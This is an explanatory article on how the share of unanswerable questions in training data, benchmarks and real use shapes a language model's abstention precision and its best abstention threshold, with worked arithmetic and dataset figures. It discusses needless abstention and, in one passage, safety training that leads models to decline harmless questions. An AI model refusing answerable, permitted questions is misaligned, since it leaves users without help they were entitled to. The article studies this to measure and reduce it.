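# When the share of unanswerable questions differs between training and real use

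## What unanswerable questions are and why their frequency matters

A language model, the kind of system behind AI chat assistants, will produce a reply to nearly any question. For some questions, the right reply is that there is no answer. Researchers call these questions unanswerable and the reply an abstention. Developers commonly teach models to abstain by mixing unanswerable questions into the training data, each paired with a response such as "I don't know". The share of unanswerable questions that developers choose for training can differ greatly from the share among users' questions, which developers do not control.

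Suppose a dishwasher company builds a support assistant to answer questions from its manuals. The manuals don't answer half of the training questions, because the engineers want the assistant to see plenty of cases where it should abstain. In a test with the same mix, 85% of its abstentions are on questions that have no answer in the manuals. Once the assistant is released, customers ask about error codes and clogged filters, which the manuals cover, and only 2% of their questions are unanswerable. Although the model hasn't changed, about nine in ten of its "I don't know" replies are now to questions the manuals answer.

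The arithmetic behind this is short, but it depends on which questions count as unanswerable, and that is less settled than it sounds.

### Three kinds of unanswerable question

Some questions have no answer anywhere. For example, a customer might ask how many units a company sold of a product it never released. This question rests on a false premise, and a good reply points that out. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should decline to answer from supplied documents, includes a similar case about a planned car called the Model Z. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) adds requests that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero. Nobody can answer many questions about the future either, such as which numbers next week's lottery will draw.

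Many questions about the future have answers, such as when the next leap day is, so grammar alone can't identify unanswerable questions. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found that a model with extra training in declining unknowable questions had not merely learned to decline questions in the future tense. The model answered 95.8% of 48 answerable questions about the future and declined all 54 unknowable questions about the present.

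In other cases an answer exists but the supplied material lacks it. The manual may not give the machine's noise level, for instance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Whether such a question is answerable depends on both the question and the material, so the dishwasher company could lower its fraction of unanswerable questions by writing a fuller manual, with the same model and the same customers.

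Finally, some questions have an answer and need no document, but the model cannot answer them correctly. Finding them requires running the model. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method for teaching abstention, puts each training question to the model and labels it "uncertain" if the model's answer is wrong. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known only if all ten were correct. By that standard, 54.95% of the test questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 75.35% of those from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, were unknown to Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta. Requiring only five correct answers out of ten would have lowered both figures, so the share of unknown questions depends on the threshold researchers choose, even for the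 same model and questions.

The share of unanswerable questions depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate questions that are flawed in themselves from questions that exceed a given model's abilities. They assign a question to the second group only after a model fails to answer it. They gave 18 models the same hard knowledge questions, without web access. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, got 0.7% right and Gemini 3 Flash got 32.3%, so over 99% of the questions were unanswerable for the first model and about 68% for the second.

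The same drift occurs between successive models from a single company. Artificial Analysis compares leading models on *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 4 percentage points more of them correctly than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a net gain of about 240 questions. This figure is a rough guide to what the models know, since a question on which a model abstains counts as not correct even if the model could have answered it. If a developer labels the training questions that the old model failed with "I don't know" and then trains the new model on them, the developer will teach the new model to abstain on some things it knows.

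Most test sets avoid this problem by leaving such questions out. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), for instance, uses five types of unanswerable question: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value that nobody can know yet, a fabricated entity and an impossible premise. The labels then hold for every model, but the test doesn't measure gaps in a particular model's knowledge. Those gaps may account for most of the questions that an assistant without documents or search should abstain on.

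Researchers also classify borderline cases differently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) classifies a question about who wrote the nonexistent novel *Starlight Reverie* as a limit of the model's knowledge. The question fits better among those with no answer, because no extra knowledge would supply an author.

### Abstaining and refusing harmful requests

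Models also decline requests that they could fulfil, because fulfilling them would do harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these refusals from cases where the model is unable to comply, while the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts both as abstention. Only the requests a model cannot fulfil matter for measuring how often users ask something unanswerable. Harmful requests have their own frequency, so a combined count would not show how often either kind occurs.

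A model's reply when it lacks knowledge can look identical to its reply when it refuses for safety. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts to compare the two in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because there is nothing to report, or if the person is a real and sensitive target, because of privacy. Each of these prompts is paired with a similar one that the model should answer. Son and colleagues measured how the model's internal activations shift between the answered and declined prompts, then compared the shift for missing knowledge with the shift for safety. At the layer where the two shifts were most alike, their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

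These kinds of declining overlap, but they are not interchangeable. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also sorted the knowledge cases correctly 80 to 86% of the time, while one trained on the knowledge cases was correct on only 58 to 63% of the safety cases, not far above guessing. Itai and colleagues found a similar overlap in a small model, Qwen3-4B. Pushing its activations along the direction for one kind of declining changed the other kinds as well.

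This makes it harder to tell why a model abstains too much. The cause could be too many unanswerable questions in training, or safety training that has led the model to decline harmless questions as well.

### Four outcomes

A question is either answerable or not, and the model either answers or abstains. That gives four cases:

| | Model abstains | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable question** | correct abstention | wrong answer |
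| **Answerable question** | false abstention | an answer, right or wrong |

Four quantities describe how the questions fall into these boxes.

- The share, written π, is the fraction of all questions that are unanswerable.
- The true abstention rate, t, is the fraction of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
- The false abstention rate, f, is the fraction of answerable questions on which the model abstains.
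- Abstention precision is the fraction of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.

Published papers use other names for t and f. Itai and colleagues call t the "abstention rate" and f the "over-abstention rate". Wen and colleagues call f the "over-conservativeness score", but use "abstention rate" for the fraction of all questions on which the model abstains. Their "abstention recall" also differs from t, because its denominator includes wrong answers to answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues use "recall" for t itself. Anyone using a figure from one paper in another paper's formula should check which quantity it measures.

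A model can correctly guess the answer to a question it does not know, and Cheng and colleagues give it credit when it does. In the table, however, every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. This is strict on lucky guesses, but it keeps the four boxes separate.

Each of t and f comes from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many questions the other row holds. Precision comes from a column. It mixes the two rows, and the share decides in what proportion:

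precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the fraction of all questions that are unanswerable and draw an abstention. The denominator adds the false abstentions.

### One model at three shares

Let the dishwasher assistant have t = 85% and f = 15%, and send it 1,000 questions. If 10% of them are unanswerable, that makes 100 unanswerable questions and 900 answerable ones. The assistant abstains on 85% of the 100, which is 85 correct abstentions, and on 15% of the 900, which is 135 false ones. Of its 220 abstentions, 85 are correct, or 38.6%. The same steps at the share used in training and at the share among the customers give the other two rows:

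| Share | Unanswerable / answerable | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 / 500 | 0.85 × 500 = 425 | 0.15 × 500 = 75 | 425 / 500 = 85% |
| 10% | 100 / 900 | 0.85 × 100 = 85 | 0.15 × 900 = 135 | 85 / 220 = 38.6% |
| 2% | 20 / 980 | 0.85 × 20 = 17 | 0.15 × 980 = 147 | 17 / 164 = 10.4% |

The model treats any given question the same way in every row, and only the share of unanswerable questions changes. At a share of 2%, there are 49 answerable questions for each unanswerable one, so the 15% of answerable questions on which the model wrongly abstains outnumber the 85% of unanswerable ones on which it rightly abstains. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where a fairly good test can still produce mostly false alarms. Below a share of 15%, most of this model's abstentions are mistakes.

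All of this assumes that t and f are fixed, which is reasonable only if customers' answerable questions resemble the answerable ones in the test, and likewise for the unanswerable ones.

As the share of unanswerable questions falls from 50% to 2%, the number that the assistant wrongly answers drops from 75 to 3. Over the same range, false abstentions nearly double, from 75 to 147. The two errors always add up to 150 because t and f happen to sum to 100% in this example. An engineer who tracked only how often the assistant chose correctly between answering and abstaining would therefore see 85% at every share and miss the change. Whether avoiding 17 invented answers justifies 147 needless abstentions depends on how harmful each error is, which also determines how much evidence the model should need before it abstains.

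The round numbers are invented, but a real model gives similar precision. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports t = 65.1% and f = 12.1% for the GPT-4 of June 2023, on a test in which about half the questions were unanswerable. With those rates, the formula gives a precision of 84% at a share of 50%, 37% at 10% and 10% at 2%. GPT-4 caught far fewer unanswerable questions than the imaginary assistant, but its precision is nearly the same because, for a given share, precision depends only on the ratio of t to f (5.4 for GPT-4 and 5.7 for the assistant). The measured f is probably somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues counted ordinary factual questions as answerable, but GPT-4 got only 53.7% of one large set of them right, so it may have abstained on some because it did not know the answer.

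A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the share of unanswerable questions in the test. Ren and colleagues divide each count by the size of its group before computing precision, which in effect sets the share at 50% whatever the test contains. This makes models comparable, but a company can't use the result alone to predict the precision its own customers will see.

This requires measuring f, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, more carefully than most tests do. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that it abstained on 30.9% of 110 false-premise questions and 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. About 34 of its 35 abstentions on the test were therefore correct. If only 2% of questions were unanswerable, the formula gives a precision of about 47%. Even that figure is uncertain,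 because the 0.7% comes from a single question and the study's margin of error for f runs from 0 to 2%. If f were 2%, precision at the same share of unanswerable questions would be 24%.

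## How often unanswerable questions occur in training data, tests and real use

The dishwasher company and its shares of unanswerable questions, 50% and 2%, are made up, but public datasets have gaps nearly as wide, sometimes between the training and test questions of a single dataset. It is much harder to find out how often real users ask unanswerable questions.

### Shares that dataset builders chose

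SQuAD 2.0 is a set of about 150,000 questions, each with a paragraph that may or may not contain the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made it by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to an older set in which every question had an answer. They paid crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions that mentioned something in the paragraph and for which the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, but a careless reader might answer with the name of the act.

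Unanswerable questions make up 33.4% of the training set (43,498 of 130,319), 50.1% of the development set, which researchers use to tune a model (5,945 of 11,873), and 48.9% of the final test set (4,332 of 8,862). Much of this difference arises because Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped articles with no unanswerable questions from the development and test sets but kept 157 such articles in the training set. Without them, the training share would have been about 44%, assuming that articles have similar numbers of answerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may explain why their models did slightly better with an abstention threshold tuned on the development set.

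The people who wrote these questions also judged them unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of them from the development set and found that 7 had an answer in the paragraph, so the true share of unanswerable questions there is probably nearer 47%. The share also determines the score a model can get by always abstaining, which is 48.9 out of 100 on the test set and would be 33 on questions with the same mix as the training set.

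In another dataset, NewsQA, crowdworkers wrote questions about news articles after seeing only a summary of each. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, just 9.5% of these questions were labeled unanswerable from the full article, and some of those labels were wrong.

The gap is wider in CLINC150, a dataset for assistants that recognise 150 kinds of request, such as transferring money or adding to a to-do list. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call any other request out of scope. One example is "how are my sports teams doing", which the assistant has no function to handle. This is much like asking a question that the manual doesn't cover. The dataset has the following mix:

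- The training set has 100 out-of-scope requests and 15,000 supported ones, a share of 0.7%.
- The validation set, which serves the same purpose as a development set, has 100 and 3,000, or 3.2%.
- The test set has 1,000 and 4,500, or 18.2%.

In a variant with 250 out-of-scope training requests, those requests still make up only 1.6% of the training data. Larson and colleagues used 100 training examples for each supported type of request because a team with a small budget could gather that many, and they used the same number for out-of-scope requests. Out-of-scope requests were also hard to collect. Even when the prompts aimed at out-of-scope topics, only about 69% of what crowdworkers wrote was out of scope, and checking it required someone who knew all 150 supported types.

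Other researchers have since changed the mix of in-scope and out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) uses no out-of-scope requests in training and puts all 1,200 in the test. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the original test share of 18.2%, but mentions two earlier papers that removed the out-of-scope requests. Two results on CLINC150 may therefore come from quite different mixes.

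The share of unanswerable questions varies just as much in other tests. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) combines 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora with 2,337 answerable ones, so 31% are unanswerable. The 1,032 were chosen from 2,858 candidates because three analysts agreed that they were unanswerable. Half the questions in (QA)², a test that *PreWoMe* (2023) describes, contain a false assumption. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which compares ways to search a document, 5 of the 51 questions have no answer in the document.

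Sometimes nobody chooses the share of unanswerable questions in a training set. In *Listen, Think, and Understand*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 3.7 million questions and answers about sound recordings, to train a model that takes audio as input. For about 6.5% of the questions, GPT-3.5 wrote that the question could not be answered from the audio. Gong and colleagues kept these questions to teach the model to recognise what it does not know. However, GPT-3.5 had only written descriptions of the recordings, so a model that receives the audio might be able to answer some of them.

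*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) also included unanswerable questions by accident. It collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions, then found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. This share of 1.8% is close to the imaginary company's 2% only because someone had looked for a suitable document for every question.

### Sufficient context

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and then answer from the results. For these assistants, the share of unanswerable questions depends on the search as well as on the users. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if the documents supplied with it support a plausible answer. The answer need not be true, so a judge can apply the definition without knowing the right answer.

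Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only information in the documents is that Ali lives in Paris. The context is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if the documents also include the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this definition, after checking that it matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases. One dataset they examined was HotpotQA, whose questions mostly require combining several facts from Wikipedia. Fewer than 12% of its training questions lacked sufficient context to be answered, compared with 56% of its development questions. Because of this mismatch, they took examples from the development set when they trained a model to say "I don't know".

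They don't explain the gap. One likely cause is a difference in difficulty. *HotpotQA* (2018) describes a training set that mixes easy, medium and hard questions, and a development set that has only hard ones. If the hard training questions, which make up 17% of the training set, lacked sufficient context as often as the development questions, at least 97% of the easy and medium ones would need to have sufficient context to keep the overall figure above 88%. That seems too high, since most medium questions also require several facts, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

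Questions labelled answerable in a dataset may still come with too little context to answer them. Joren and colleagues also tested Musique, which supplies 20 passages with each question. They used the version that contains only questions labelled answerable, and Gemini classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of them. The figure was 22.6% for FreshQA, where people had picked web pages that should support each answer.

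These percentages overstate the share of unanswerable questions for an assistant that may also use its own knowledge. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, often from memory and sometimes by guessing right on a yes/no question. An assistant that must answer only from the documents should abstain on all of them.

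### Search queries

The Google searches in Natural Questions are closer to real use. An annotator received one Wikipedia page for each query and looked for a paragraph that answered it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) reports that 50.1% of the training queries were unanswerable by this test. The figure was 59.9% for TyDi QA, a similar dataset in which native speakers of 11 languages wrote questions they wanted answered.

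Both figures measure whether a question can be answered from one page. Asai and Choi searched the web for answers to 450 queries labeled unanswerable in the Natural Questions development set. About half were valid questions that came with the wrong page or needed more than one paragraph to answer. Another 38% were too vague or malformed to have a definite answer, and 3% had a false premise. In the remaining 8%, the answer was on the page but the annotators had missed it.

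The main problem in TyDi QA was that questions came with the wrong pages. For example, a Japanese question about how old Vince Lombardi was when he died came with a page about a voice actor who had played a character named Vincent.

An assistant that could search the whole web would therefore face a much lower share of unanswerable questions. If the same breakdown held for the training queries, those with a false premise or no clear meaning would be 41% of the 50.1%, or about 21% of all queries. That may be too high, because Natural Questions classed only 14% of all its queries as bad questions, which suggests a share nearer 15%.

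*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 unanswerable queries from Natural Questions and classified 20 of them as non-questions, including "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". In the same study, legal experts examined 573 questions about companies' privacy policies that the policies did not answer. Among the relevant questions, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Of the rest, 95.7% were reasonable questions that a reader could expect a privacy policy to cover.

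The measured share of unanswerable questions also depends on how many annotators label each one. In Natural Questions, one annotator labelled each training query, but five labelled each development query, which counts as answerable if at least two of them found an answer. Under this more generous rule, 41.1% of the development queries are unanswerable. Asai and Choi calculate that two annotators agreed on whether a query was answerable only 78.9% of the time.

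People also disagree about whether a question can be answered when the dataset already gives an answer. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes/no questions that had answers in the original datasets, and marked 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from another dataset, BoolQ, as unanswerable. One BoolQ question asked whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage did not mention Australia.

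### Questions with false assumptions

Estimates of how often people ask questions with false assumptions vary even more. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) examined 100 unanswerable queries from Natural Questions that ask who, what, when and so on. Two of them compared each query with its Wikipedia page and agreed that 30 were unanswerable because the page did not confirm something the query assumed. One example is a query for the stock symbol of Mars candy, though Mars is not publicly traded. Kim and colleagues estimate that such unconfirmed assumptions account for about 21% of all unanswerable queries in the dataset.

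Asai and Choi's figure for the same dataset is 3%. Most of the difference is probably due to their definitions. Asai and Choi counted an assumption only if it was false, while Kim and colleagues counted any that the page did not confirm.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studied questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question alongside its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment corrected an assumption in the question. A third settled disagreements. Of 8,466 questions, 26% contained a false assumption. For example, one person asked what uses the 70 GB that seems to be missing from a 1 TB hard disk, but no space is missing because the disk's size is being measured in two different units.

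Another study of the same forum found false assumptions in only 10% of questions. Yu and colleagues say the figure is lower because that study, unlike theirs, did not count comments that only partly reject an assumption. Fewer than 5% of the queries in Natural Questions have a false assumption by Yu and colleagues' definition, probably because the dataset's builders filtered the queries heavily.

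A chatbot's users might fall anywhere in this range. People post on the forum when something puzzles them, often because they have misunderstood it, whereas someone asking for a shop's opening hours has little to misunderstand. Yu and colleagues also argue that correcting a question's false assumption can answer it. A developer who trains a model to do this, and doesn't count the correction as an abstention, would leave these questions out of the unanswerable share.

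### Chatbot logs

Records of what people ask a working assistant would be the best evidence. Three recent studies had such records, but none reports what fraction of the questions was unanswerable.

*Marcel* (2025) describes a chatbot for university applicants. After its release, the chatbot abstained on several real questions, either because its document collection was incomplete or because the university's website lacked the information. The chatbot had few users at that point, and the study gives examples instead of a rate.

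*What Students Actually Ask* (2026) classified 4,093 queries to a student support service that combines staff, other students and an AI assistant. At least 833 (20.4%) were status enquiries. If these were about individual students' cases, no collection of general documents could answer them. The AI assistant resolved only 11 of the 833, but the service sent many queries elsewhere, so this doesn't show that the assistant would have failed on the rest. The categories are rough because the automatic rules that assigned them were right for 75% of a checked sample.

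*AskALCF* (2026) examined 2,174 replies from a support assistant for supercomputer users, using an automatic system to find failures and sort them by cause. After the system's developers revised their test for retrieval problems, it reclassified hundreds of replies from the same conversations that it had previously been unable to explain. It attributed 150 of them to missing knowledge and 147 to poor retrieval, and found nothing wrong with another 198.

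The share of unanswerable questions also depends on how repeated questions are counted. The 1,229 sessions in *AskALCF* began with 927 distinct questions, and the most common one appeared 33 times. If that question were unanswerable, it would add 2.7 percentage points to the unanswerable share of opening questions when every session is counted, but only 0.1 points when each distinct question is counted once.

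The table brings the main figures together.

| Questions | Share unanswerable | Who judged, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, training | 33.4% | The crowdworkers who wrote them, against one paragraph |
| SQuAD 2.0, development | 50.1% | As above |
| SQuAD 2.0, test | 48.9% | As above |
| CLINC150, training | 0.7% | The dataset's builders, against 150 supported requests |
| CLINC150, test | 18.2% | As above |
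| HotpotQA, training | Under 12% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, against the supplied documents |
| HotpotQA, development | 56% | As above |
| Natural Questions, training | 50.1% | One annotator, against one Wikipedia page |
| Natural Questions, development | 41.1% | Five annotators, against one Wikipedia page |
| TyDi QA, training | 59.9% | Annotators, against one Wikipedia page |
| Reddit forum | 26% (false assumptions only) | Two or three annotators, against the top comment |
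| Users' questions to a released chatbot | No figure found | – |

### Why the real share is hard to know

Developers most need the last row of the table. A company has its own logs, but they record only questions and replies, not whether an answer existed. Counting abstentions doesn't help much, because the dishwasher assistant abstains on 16.4% of all questions when only 2% are unanswerable.

The company could pay people to label a sample, but the labels would have to be very accurate. In the yes/no datasets, annotators rejected 9 to 13% of the questions that were supposed to have answers. Errors or disagreements on that scale would obscure a real share of unanswerable questions of only 2%.

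The share of unanswerable questions can also change while the users' questions stay the same. A better search engine finds answers that the old one missed, and a longer excerpt can include answers that a shorter one leaves out. Joren and colleagues found that somewhat fewer questions had sufficient context when documents were cut to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) than when they were cut to 6,000. A share that the company measured before such a change may be wrong afterwards.

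Users' behavior can also change the share of unanswerable questions. Larson and colleagues expect out-of-scope requests because most people don't know exactly what an assistant can do, and they note that a reply declining a request can tell them. A customer who learns that the dishwasher assistant can't answer questions about deliveries may stop asking them, which lowers the share. Another may rephrase the same question three times, which raises it. An assistant that abstains too often can also drive away people whose questions it could have answered, and the questions they stop asking won't appear in the logs.

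## How the training share affects the threshold for abstaining

The dishwasher company chose the share of unanswerable questions in its training data, though it may never learn the share among its customers' questions. So far, the assistant has treated each question the same way whatever the mix, but the training share can also change how much evidence the assistant needs before it abstains.

The argument for this has four premises:

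1. Training brings a model's score for a question close to the probability that such a question is unanswerable in the training data.
2. That probability depends on the training share as well as on the question.
3. The model abstains when its score passes a fixed level.
4. Customers' answerable questions resemble the answerable ones in training, and likewise for the unanswerable ones, but the two kinds come in different proportions.

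If all four hold, a model abstains too readily when the training share is higher than the real share, and too rarely when it is lower.

### How the share gets into the score

Fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to abstain, raises the probability the model gives each target reply. Suppose 100 training questions look alike to the model, and 30 of them have "I don't know" as the target. If the model gives "I don't know" the same probability s on all 100, the part of its training loss that depends on s averages −0.3 ln s − 0.7 ln(1 − s), which is smallest when s = 0.3. A model that fits its data well therefore gives "I don't know" a probability equal to its frequency as the target among similar training questions.

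When a question gives no hint either way, the best score is the training share. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, make the same point about classifiers in general. If there are nine negative cases for each positive one, a calibrated model with no other information gives each case a 10% probability of being positive.

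Most questions do give a hint. Let L, the likelihood ratio, be how many times more common such a question is among unanswerable questions than among answerable ones. Bayes' rule combines L with the share, π, to give q, the probability that the question is unanswerable:

q / (1 − q) = L × π / (1 − π)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln L + ln(π / (1 − π))

The left side is called the log-odds. On the right, ln L depends on the question, while ln(π / (1 − π)) depends only on the share, so changing the share moves the log-odds of every question by the same amount. The share term is 0 at a share of 50%, −2.20 at 10% and −3.89 at 2%.

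For example, suppose questions about noise are four times as common among unanswerable questions as among answerable ones, so L = 4. A model trained at a share of 50% gives such a question a score of 80%. At a share of 10%, the odds are 4 to 9 and the score is 31%. At 2%, the score is 7.5%. If the threshold for abstaining is 50% for all three models, only the one trained at a share of 50% abstains on these questions.

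### The best threshold when both errors cost the same

If a needless abstention is exactly as bad as an invented answer, the model should abstain whenever the question is more likely to be unanswerable than not. That means q / (1 − q) > 1, or

L > (1 − π) / π

Abstaining is justified only when the likelihood ratio L, which compares "unanswerable" with "answerable", exceeds 1 if 50% of real questions are unanswerable, 9 if 10% are, and 49 if 2% are. A model trained with a 50% share abstains as soon as L passes 1, so when the real share is 2%, it abstains on far too little evidence.

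The damage depends on how well the evidence separates the two kinds of question. Suppose the evidence in each question is a single number. For each kind of question, this number follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for answerable questions and 2.07 for unanswerable ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 halfway between the means, at 1.035. About 85% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones lie above that point, matching the dishwasher assistant's true abstention rate (t) and false abstention rate (f).

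At a real share of 10%, the best cutoff is 1.035 + ln 9 / 2.07 = 2.10, the point where the likelihood ratio reaches 9. The table gives the results for three shares. A wrong decision is either abstaining on an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one.

| Real share | Best cutoff | t | f | Wrong decisions at the best cutoff | Wrong decisions at the 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
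| 50% | 1.04 | 85% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 49% | 1.8% | 6.7% | 15% |
| 2% | 2.92 | 20% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |

If 10% of questions in real use are unanswerable, an assistant that never abstained would make the wrong decision only on those 10%. The assistant with the 50% cutoff makes wrong decisions more often.

When 10% of questions are unanswerable, the better cutoff reduces needless abstentions from 135 to 16 per 1,000 questions, but it raises invented answers from 15 to 51. Many developers would reject that trade because they consider an invented answer much worse than an "I don't know".

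### Unequal costs

Let W be the cost of answering an unanswerable question and N the cost of needlessly abstaining, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. Abstaining has an expected cost of (1 − q)N, and answering has an expected cost of qW. The model should abstain when answering costs more:

q > N / (N + W)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any choice between two classes. His version also lets right decisions have costs, in which case N and W become the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one. In terms of the evidence, the rule is

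L > (1 − π) / π × N / W

With the same two bell curves and a real share of 10%, the best threshold depends on the costs as follows:

| Cost of an invented answer, relative to a needless abstention | Likelihood ratio needed | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 49% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 69% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 85% | 15% |

The assistant in the last row is the same as the one trained at a share of 50%. If 10% of questions in real use are unanswerable, its threshold is right when an invented answer is nine times as bad as a needless abstention. If only 2% are unanswerable, an invented answer would have to be 49 times as bad.

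Elkan's paper also gives the formula for changing the threshold through the training data. Multiplying the number of negative examples, here the answerable questions, by p / (1 − p) makes a learner that uses a threshold of 50% act as if the threshold were p. If a company starts with 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones and keeps only 100 of the 900, it has multiplied the answerable questions by 1/9, so p is 10%. By balancing its data, the company has in effect treated inventing an answer as nine times as bad as abstaining on an answerable question, which it may not have intended.

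Elkan advises against setting costs this way. He recommends training on the data as they come, then applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. One of his reasons is that rebalancing changes little else in the standard classifiers of the time. In a Bayesian classifier, for instance, it changes only the estimated share of each class. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Maloof likewise found in a 2003 experiment that adding or removing examples of one class gave almost the same results as moving the threshold.

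Developers may still have reason to include a larger share of unanswerable questions in training than users ask. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, a common method for simplifying decision trees often produces a tree that always predicts the common class. A language model trained on only a handful of unanswerable questions might likewise fail to learn to recognize them. The developer could include many of them in training and then raise the threshold for abstaining to suit their share in real use.

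Elkan's rule fits questions that are either answerable or not. Chow's 1970 rule is more natural for a question that has an answer the model may not know. Under Chow's rule, the model abstains when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

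The share of unanswerable questions also affects the chance that an answer is correct. Suppose a question gives no hint whether it is answerable, and the model would answer it correctly 90% of the time if it is. If 10% of questions in real use are unanswerable, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the model should answer. If the model learned from a training set where 50% were unanswerable, it would put the chance at 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% and abstain.

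### Thresholds from reinforcement learning

Developers also teach abstention by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward then determines how much each kind of mistake counts. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models on competition maths problems, some of which another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

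Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and a the chance that the model answers it correctly if it is answerable. Abstaining earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q)a. The model does best by abstaining when q > (1 − q)a, which is the same as

q / (1 − q) > a

If the model is sure to solve any answerable problem, a is 1 and it should abstain when q is above 50%, as before. On harder problems the threshold is lower, because the model gives up less reward by abstaining. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, without any unanswerable problems, and it solved 90% of grade-school problems (a = 0.9) and 25% of olympiad problems (a = 0.25). At those rates, abstaining earns more reward on average when q exceeds 47% for the grade-school problems and 20% for the olympiad problems.

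Adding Bayes' rule brings in the share:

L > a(1 − π) / π

If 10% of training problems are unanswerable and the model solves half of the answerable ones (a = 0.5), it should abstain when the likelihood ratio exceeds 4.5. That is half the threshold for a model that always solves answerable problems. Raising the training share to 50% lowers the threshold to 0.5, so the model should abstain even on some problems that look more like answerable ones. With this reward, a higher training share and harder problems both make the model more likely to abstain.

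Ordinary fine-tuning can lead to much the same rule. Suppose the model always gives its most probable reply. "I don't know" has probability q, and the answers share the remaining 1 − q. If the most likely answer has a fraction a of that remainder, the model says "I don't know" when q > (1 − q)a. This can happen even when q is well below 50%, because the rest of the probability is spread over many answers. Real models choose a reply one token at a time, so this is only an approximation.

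Other rewards penalise wrong answers directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this threshold stays at 50% whatever the mix of easy and hard questions in training. For a penalty of λ instead of 1, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold of λ / (1 + λ).

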